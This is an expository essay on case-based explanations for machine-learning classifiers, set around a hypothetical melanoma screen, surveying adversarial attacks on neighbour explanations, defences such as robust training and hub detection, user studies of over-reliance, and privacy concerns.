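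Suppose a doctor working for the insurer sees a photograph and thinks there is a 20% chance that the lesion is a melanoma. The screen then shows ten neighbours, all benign. If she believes this happens five times as often for benign lesions as for melanomas, the odds of melanoma fall from 0.25 to 0.05, and her estimate drops to about 5%. But if the applicant forged the photograph, it would have ten benign neighbours whatever the lesion was, so the neighbours are no evidence and she should have stayed at 20%.

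Without the neighbours, she would have had only the network's output to weigh against her own suspicion. The neighbours come from the same embedding as the output, so one change to the photograph can corrupt both, even though the neighbours look like a second opinion. The explanation may still be faithful. In Papernot and McDaniel's method, the neighbours determine the output, so after the attack they accurately show how the method reached the wrong answer.

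Forged neighbours can also reveal the attack. Anyone who saw a picture of a car explained by ten pictures of dogs would know that something was wrong. The danger is greatest where readers can't easily see that the cases don't match, as with early melanomas and ordinary moles, which most people have difficulty telling apart.

### Tampering with the case store

An attacker who can add cases to the store can leave the photograph under examination unaltered. Sabour and colleagues found that an altered image was often its guide's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than real images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. An attacker who has the target photograph can therefore use it as the guide, alter ten pictures of harmless moles to match it, and submit them to the store. The screen would probably show those ten moles, and biopsies would confirm that all ten labels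 were correct.

Planting these cases changes the explanation but not the network's output, unless the hospital retrains the network on the new photographs. If the network outputs "malignant" and all ten neighbours are benign, the mismatch is a warning. But if the network mistakenly outputs "benign", the planted cases make the mistake look correct. Retraining may also move the embeddings and separate the planted cases from their target.

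One planted item can also affect thousands of searches. Zhang and colleagues made artificial hubs for systems that find photographs from captions. They averaged the embeddings of 100 captions and slightly altered an arbitrary photograph so that its embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as that average. In one test, the photograph came first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions (about 85%). In those tests, the share of captions for which a correct photograph came first fell from 48% to 11%.

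The attack works so well partly because captions and photographs occupy different parts of the embedding space. A photograph's average cosine similarity to its own caption was only 0.31, while the altered photograph reached 0.39 with captions in general. Photographs are closer to each other than to captions, so a hub has more competition when the search compares photographs with photographs, as the lesion screen does. In a photograph-to-photograph test with 200 stored bird pictures, a hub came first in only 5.5% of searches but was in the top ten in 88%, compared with about 5% for a picture chosen at random. A store of 20,000 lesions would probably be harder to dominate, but the lesion screen shows ten cases, so a hub doesn't have to come first to affect the count.

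Hubs can also target one topic. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions by meaning and made a hub for each group. These hubs ranked first for essentially every caption in their own group, but for only 8.6% of captions overall. An attacker could aim a benign hub at one type of melanoma, and most patients' screens would look normal.

### Choosing a model for its influence scores

Whoever trains a model can manipulate explanations based on influence. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, consider a market in which sellers of training data earn more if their data have more influence. The trainer secretly works with one seller and looks for a slightly different model that is about as accurate and for which the correct scores favour that seller. He can't invent the scores, because an auditor who can submit test cases could detect that they don't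 follow the formula.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on the last layer of an image network, using three collections of photographs. For each collection, they picked 50 training cases and tried to make each one the most influential over the whole test set. They succeeded for 64%, 88% and 74% of the cases while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. Giving the chosen case more weight in training never worked within that limit.

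They also proved that no choice of model can manipulate the scores of certain cases. For example, in their formula for logistic regression, a case whose features are all zero has no influence, regardless of the model's weights.

Multiplying all the weights by a constant can be enough if the aim is only to disturb the influence scores. In logistic regression, a case's influence is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the case's label. Suppose two benign lesions have model scores of 1 and 2 for "benign". Their values of 1 − p are 0.27 and 0.12, so by this factor the first counts about twice as much as the second. Tripling the weights leaves every diagnosis unchanged, but the model scores become 3 and 6 and the values of 1 − p become 0.047 and 0.0025, so the first now counts about 19 times as much.

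A bank could use the same trick to make its refusals appear to be based on respectable precedents. Checking the calculation wouldn't expose the trick, because the scores would be correct for the bank's model. An auditor would need to see the training records or retrain the model independently.

### Robust training

The most direct defence against forged inputs is to change the embedding. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training cases. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that a small change δ can cause:

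minimise over θ: average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, repeated Sabour and colleagues' kind of search on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. With ordinary networks, they could match a target image's embedding while staying close to the original image. With adversarially trained networks, they couldn't get close to the target's embedding unless they allowed changes much larger than those used in training, and the resulting images looked like the target. If this held for lesions, the applicant could reach a benign neighbourhood only by making his melanoma look like a mole, which the nurse would notice.

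The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy, as Hoffmann and colleagues found with their bird classifier, though the loss is smaller in other settings. Developers also have to decide which changes should not affect the network's output, and a faint change in a lesion's border may be what a doctor needs it to detect. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about retrieval, where the system has to be sensitive to small differences to tell stored items apart. They add that adversarial training is hard to scale to the large models used in retrieval systems.

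### Provable bounds

If a classifier uses only the single nearest case, we can calculate a distance within which no change to the input can affect the output. Suppose the nearest benign lesion is at distance 2 and the nearest malignant one is at distance 5. Moving the input by r makes the first distance at most 2 + r and the second at least 5 − r. These bounds are equal when r is 1.5, so any smaller change leaves the output "benign".

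If the distances are between pixels, this guarantee applies to the photograph itself. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 tests, plain nearest-neighbour search on pixels held up better than Papernot and McDaniel's method. Its accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 85.1% when each pixel could change by 0.2, though larger changes defeated it too. But such classifiers are slow on large collections and have low accuracy on most realistic data, according to *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019).

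Sitawarin and Wagner also describe a theoretical result by Wang and colleagues, who worked out how many neighbours a classifier needs to become nearly as robust as the best possible one. Because that number is too large to be practical, Wang and colleagues proposed using one neighbour and deleting some of the training cases. Their method works only with two classes, such as "benign" and "malignant", and the deleted cases could no longer serve as precedents.

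With embeddings, the guarantee is much weaker. Let L be the furthest an embedding can move when the photograph changes by one unit. The safe change is then 1.5/L, and L can be very large for a deep network. The exact list of cases is even less stable than the output. If the tenth-nearest lesion is at distance 4.00 and the eleventh at 4.01, the same reasoning guarantees an unchanged list only for changes smaller than 0.01/(2L). Losing the tenth case does far less harm than having all ten replaced, but the guarantee for the list covers only tiny changes when distances are this close together.

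Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, try to enlarge this safe range. For each new image, they briefly retrain the network so that adding a special pattern to the image moves it into an extra, artificial class. They then add the pattern to every stored image and rank the images by how strongly the network assigns them to that class. They prove that the ranking is stable for changes up to γ/(2L), where γ is the margin by which the artificial class outscores the others.

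The proof covers changes made after the retraining, but the applicant's photograph is already altered when the insurer receives it, so the network would be retrained around the forgery. The method also needs a separate round of training for every patient, and its neighbours come from a modified network rather than the one whose output they are supposed to explain.

### Vetting the store and finding hubs

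A hospital can limit who adds photographs to the store and have an expert check each diagnosis. This would catch false labels but not the altered moles, whose labels are correct. An automatic filter that removes photographs with a high loss might do better. If the target is a melanoma that the network recognises, the network will also classify a mole altered to match it as malignant. This contradicts the mole's benign label, so the photograph will have a high loss and be removed. But if the network mistakes the target for a benign lesion, which is when the planted moles do most harm, the altered photograph will have a low loss and pass the filter.

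Filtering out high-loss cases also removes genuine ones. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) reports that existing methods are not robust to "class outliers", training cases with a high loss, and that suppressing them can make explanations less correct. A rare melanoma that looks like a mole would be such an outlier, and it may be the most important stored precedent.

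Hubs are easier to find because they appear in so many lists. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, built a tool that runs thousands of sample searches and flags items that appear far more often than the median item. It also checks whether the searches that find an item cover many unrelated topics. They planted ten hubs among about 5,000 photographs. The tool ranked nine of them among the ten most suspicious items and all ten among the top twenty.

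Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to detect. When Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless hubs that appeared in all kinds of searches, the detector's ten most suspicious items included none of the planted ones. Limiting the sample searches to the right topic revealed all ten, but a hospital would have to repeat the scan for each type of lesion. The attackers in these tests also didn't try to avoid the detector. Ten mole images planted to match one photograph would appear in few other search results, so counting appearances wouldn't reveal them.

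Another defence lowers the similarity scores of items that match too many typical searches. Zhang and colleagues' general hubs came first for 85% of captions without this defence and 0% with it, although they still reached the top ten for 12%. Hubs aimed at one group of captions still came first for 95% of their targets. With a faster version of the defence, general hubs reached the top ten for 45% of captions.

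### Comparing independent embeddings

A forgery made for one network may not work on another, so the hospital could find the neighbours with two separately trained networks and check whether the results differ. The evidence for this defence is indirect but fairly encouraging. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually didn't give them the guide's class. The second network might therefore misclassify an applicant's forged photograph without placing it among benign moles.

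The networks have to be really different, however. Zhang and colleagues built hubs using three encoders and tested them on a fourth. The hubs ranked first for about 77% of captions when the fourth encoder was closely related to one of the three, and for 0.2% or less when it wasn't. An attacker who knows both of the hospital's networks could also design a photograph to fool both at once.

Honest photographs will cause disagreements too, because the same input often has different neighbours in separately trained networks. Comparing the neighbours' labels instead of the individual cases would reduce false alarms. But suppose the labels still disagree for 5% of honest photographs and 90% of forged ones, and one photograph in 10,000 is forged. Only about one alarm in 550 would then come from a forged photograph. The insurer could still ask everyone who triggers an alarm to see a dermatologist,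 which would mean examining about 5% of applicants.

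## What people conclude from similar cases

Similar past cases help only readers who use them well, and they do most harm when they are misleading and the reader believes them. Some researchers have asked people how fair or convincing explanations by past cases seem. Others have measured whether these explanations improve people's decisions, which matters more.

### Ratings of fairness and confidence

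Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four ways of explaining an automated decision, such as refusing someone a loan or the cheapest car insurance. The case-based style described one similar past customer, like Claire, who had an accident. The input influence style listed how strongly each feature counted for or against the person, and the sensitivity style showed how much a feature would have to change to alter the decision. The demographic style gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or income. The researchers invented all the decisions and explanations, and every decision went against the person.

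In one experiment, 65 people read about someone who had received unfavourable decisions from four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. They rated the case-based style consistently lower than the sensitivity style, for both the fairness of the process and the factors it used. In a larger experiment, 325 people each saw only one style or no explanation, and the differences largely disappeared. Most applicants deal with one lender at a time, so the larger experiment is probably closer to real life.

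In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues tested the same four styles on the outputs of a real model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. 160 online workers each rated the fairness of six predictions. The researchers concluded that people see case-based explanations as less fair in general, but the differences from the influence and demographic styles were not quite significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08). Dodge later cited both studies as evidence that people dislike explanations by past cases, though even together they are fairly weak evidence for this.

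A low rating may also mean that the explanation worked. One participant objected that a defendant had been compared with only 22 identical people, of whom just over half had reoffended. If the figure was 12 out of 22, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 73%, so she was right to find it unconvincing. The experiment also included unusually many borderline predictions. For two of the six defendants shown to each participant, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction, which was true of only 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases. The model's predictions in such cases had an average probability of just 52%. Past cases tend to be evenly split near the decision boundary, so the choice of defendants probably made the case-based style look worse than it would in ordinary use.

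Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, built a program that predicted blood-alcohol levels, and people rated its case-based explanations significantly more convincing than rule-based ones. The study had 37 participants, according to Gates and Leake's *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. Hanawa and colleagues cite it as showing that past cases give people more confidence than a list of contributing features does, but it compared cases with rules. It also measured only how convincing the explanations were, so a case that convinced people of a wrong prediction would have scored just as well.

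### Following wrong advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested how examples affect decisions by asking 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it. In each situation, participants chose between a higher and a lower dose of insulin than usual, with advice from a program that was right two-thirds of the time. One group saw only the advice, another also saw a rule, and a third saw the advice with two examples. If the program advised a lower dose on an 8-degree day, the third group might read that the same advice proved correct yesterday at 7 degrees and that a normal dose proved correct two months ago at 31 degrees.

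Participants first practised on 18 situations and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. They then made 30 decisions without feedback. Those who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules also followed it more often, but by a smaller margin.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the participants' accuracy. If the examples had led people to follow more of the right advice and no more of the wrong advice, accuracy would have risen as much as the rate of following advice did. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. But the group with examples had the highest accuracy, and with about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real improvement.

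But higher accuracy wouldn't have shown that people had become better at spotting mistakes. Suppose someone follows 70% of the program's advice, chosen at random. She will be right 57% of the time. If examples persuade her to follow 85%, still at random, she will be right 62% of the time, because the program is right more often than it is wrong. To learn whether the ten lesions help a doctor, a hospital would have to measure separately how often she accepts correct outputs and how often she accepts incorrect ones.

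In an experiment with another 45 people, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict the program's advice in new situations. Neither examples nor rules made a significant difference. Only the rules helped people identify which factor had decided the advice. People's ratings of how well they understood the program were unrelated to how well they did on either test, so asking doctors whether the ten lesions help them understand the network would not reliably show whether they do.

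### Catching mistakes

Two other studies found that examples helped people reject wrong outputs. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with help from an AI system. Some explanations scored each feature's importance, and others showed two similar training examples, each with the system's prediction and the true label.

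The feature scores didn't improve people's decisions compared with working alone, and they made people more likely to follow the system when it was wrong. The examples reduced this over-reliance, and people who used them did better than either people or the system alone.

This is encouraging, but the participants were unusual. Nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees, and just as many either used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Thinking aloud may also have made them pay more attention to the explanations. A busy doctor might only glance at the ten lesions.

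In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) ran a much larger study with members of the public. In it, 354 participants judged photographs of everyday objects and animals, and 355 judged photographs of birds. Each person saw 30 photographs labelled by an AI system and decided whether each label was correct. Some saw no explanation, some saw up to five similar training photographs with the same label, and some saw such photographs with boxes marking the five pairs of patches the system had matched.

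The explanations with marked patches helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other kind. In one example, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier labelled an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute because the photograph had the same blue sky and clouds as many pictures of parachutes. A person who sees those neighbours can tell what went wrong. When a mistake of this kind is less obvious, marked patches can reveal it by showing whether the system matched the animal or the background.

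Nguyen and colleagues also found that people and the system together were more accurate than either alone. The system handled the photographs on which its confidence was high and people handled the rest, so some of the improvement came from dividing the work this way.

The researchers chose equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs for each kind of explanation. This made it easier to measure how well people detected mistakes, but a useful medical system would be right far more often. Suppose that showing past cases makes doctors reject 70% of wrong outputs instead of 60%, but also 8% of right outputs instead of 4%. The number of correct decisions in 1,000 then depends on how often the system is wrong:

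| Outputs shown to the doctors | Correct decisions without past cases | Correct decisions with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| 500 right, 500 wrong | 780 | 810 |
| 950 right, 50 wrong | 942 | 909 |

The same change in behaviour improves accuracy in the balanced test and reduces it in the more realistic one. The change might still be worthwhile, because doctors would catch five more mistakes, though they would also make 38 more unnecessary rejections. If all five were missed melanomas, and each was 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the hospital should show the cases.

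### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them alone why examples helped in some and misled people in others. Three differences seem especially important:

| Study | What the readers knew | How the display could reveal a mistake | Effect of past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Little about diabetes | Hardly at all, because one example always supported the advice | People followed the advice more often |
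| Chen and colleagues | Something about incomes and jobs | The true label of a similar case could differ from the prediction | People followed less wrong advice |
| Nguyen and colleagues | What most of the objects look like | The photographs or patches could look different | People rejected more wrong labels when patches were marked |

Chen and colleagues describe three ways their participants came to override the system. Some had a strong opinion about the answer before considering the system's. Some saw that the explanation relied on a feature that shouldn't matter. Others knew what AI systems tend to get wrong and recognised signs that a prediction was unreliable. All three depend on knowledge that people bring to the task. Van der Waa and colleagues deliberately excluded people who knew a lot about diabetes, so their participants had less knowledge with which to question a persuasive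 example. A dermatologist knows much more about skin lesions than those participants did about insulin, but she needs the most help with lesions she can't confidently diagnose, and for those she is also least able to judge whether the past cases she is shown are relevant.

When two pictures look alike, a reader can easily assume that the likeness she sees is the reason for the output. Baniecki and Biecek call this danger visual confirmation bias. They cite HIVE, a large 2022 study by Kim and colleagues that compared people's responses to prototype networks with their responses to heat maps of the important parts of an image. The bias is one reason to worry about networks that can match a bird's eye with a car's headlight. An ibex and a parachute look too different to mislead anyone in this way. Early melanomas and ordinary moles often look alike, so the lesion screen is more like the case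 of the eye and the headlight.

**Opposing cases.** Van der Waa and colleagues included a case with the opposite outcome in every example-based explanation, which could be expected to reduce over-reliance, but people still followed the advice more often. The opposing case came from a clearly different situation, such as a day at 31 degrees when today it is 8, so it showed where the advice would change but gave no reason to doubt the advice for today. The supporting case was always one where the same advice had proved correct, so explanations for right and wrong advice looked much the same.

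A malignant lesion among the ten nearest cases is a different kind of opposing case, because it appears only if the stored cases near this patient differ in diagnosis. Its presence or absence therefore gives the doctor some information about how likely the output is to be wrong. A relevance measure such as gradient cosine, which nearly always retrieves cases that match the output, would remove that information.

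Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, tried a display that showed a similar case, described how it differed from the new one, and gave the program's confidence level. If that level was low, the display added an opposing case. In a preliminary test with 12 people, such notes of caution appeared to reduce users' confidence. People ought to be less confident when the program is uncertain, though Nugent and colleagues describe this effect as damage. The important question is whether users' confidence fell more for wrong outputs than for right ones.

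Effort also matters. Chen and colleagues review evidence that people weigh the work of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the output. In one earlier experiment, making people slow down and think reduced their over-reliance on the system, but they liked it less. Nguyen and colleagues showed at most five photographs because earlier work had found explanations with ten or more hard to interpret, and the lesion screen shows too many by that standard.

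### Few tests with users

Researchers have proposed far more explanations by past cases than they have tested on people. Keane and Kenny's survey found fewer than five papers that adequately tested whether past cases made a model easier for users to interpret. Dodge describes this as a survey of 1,102 papers, which overstates the shortage because most of those search results didn't describe a relevant system. But fewer than five is still very few for the 21 relevant systems.

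Gates and Leake reviewed 16 projects on how to explain systems that reason from cases, and found that only five included tests with people. These included the blood-alcohol study with 37 participants, Nugent and colleagues' follow-up with 12, and a test of a drug-design tool with two experts. In another of the five, 11 people used a visual display of similar cases to choose breast cancer treatments and rated their confidence in each choice.

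The largest of the five studies tested medical advice. Walsh and Cunningham's *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (2006) describes a program for patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The program supports its recommendation with past cases, a text about their relevant features, and an estimate of its own confidence. Gates and Leake report that 106 experts judged how confident they were in the system and whether the past case was appropriate. Another 14 judged whether the chosen case or the nearest neighbour explained the decision better. These expert opinions are useful, but they don't show whether patients would get better treatment.

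A hospital could learn more by giving doctors the same patients and outputs with different displays. One group would see only the output, a second would also see ten neighbours with any diagnosis, and a third would also see ten neighbours whose diagnoses matched the output. If the second group rejected more wrong outputs than the third, the hospital would know that seeing cases with other diagnoses helped doctors catch errors.

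### Other people's records

Even if a display helped doctors, the hospital might not be allowed to show it to everyone. Dodge points out that explaining an output by past cases requires access to the training data and permission to show it. A hospital could delete its photographs after training a neural network and still use the network, but it could no longer retrieve images of similar lesions. If a patient asked the hospital to remove her photograph, the hospital would lose a precedent that might have helped someone else.

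Even without a name, a combination of ordinary details can identify someone. Suppose a hospital serves 100,000 people and a displayed case describes a 62-year-old woman from a particular neighbourhood. If one person in 80 is 62, half are women and one in 50 lives there, only about 12 people fit the description. A neighbour who knows that one of them had a mole removed in March could probably work out whose diagnosis is on the screen.

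The hospital could leave out such details, but some of them make a case useful. To judge how relevant a stored case is, the doctor needs to know the patient's age and whether the lesion had recently changed. Cropping a photograph to a small patch may hide a tattoo or a scar, but it also makes a misleading match harder to notice.

Showing only totals would reveal less about each person than showing individual cases, but totals for small groups can still expose someone. If a bank tells an applicant that all ten people with exactly his recorded features defaulted, and he can identify one of them, he learns that she defaulted. A larger group would protect her better, but its members would be less similar to him.

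Past cases can reveal private information about other people, and how much this matters depends on who reads the explanation. A doctor may already have permission to look at other patients' records, but a patient or loan applicant usually has no right to see other people's. In Dodge's example, a delivery robot makes a mistake with Alice's package. A developer might need to see the robot's previous deliveries to find out why, but it is much less clear that Alice should see them. Binns and colleagues note that European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. An insurer that used past cases to meet this requirement would be telling one customer about another's age, driving habits and accidents.
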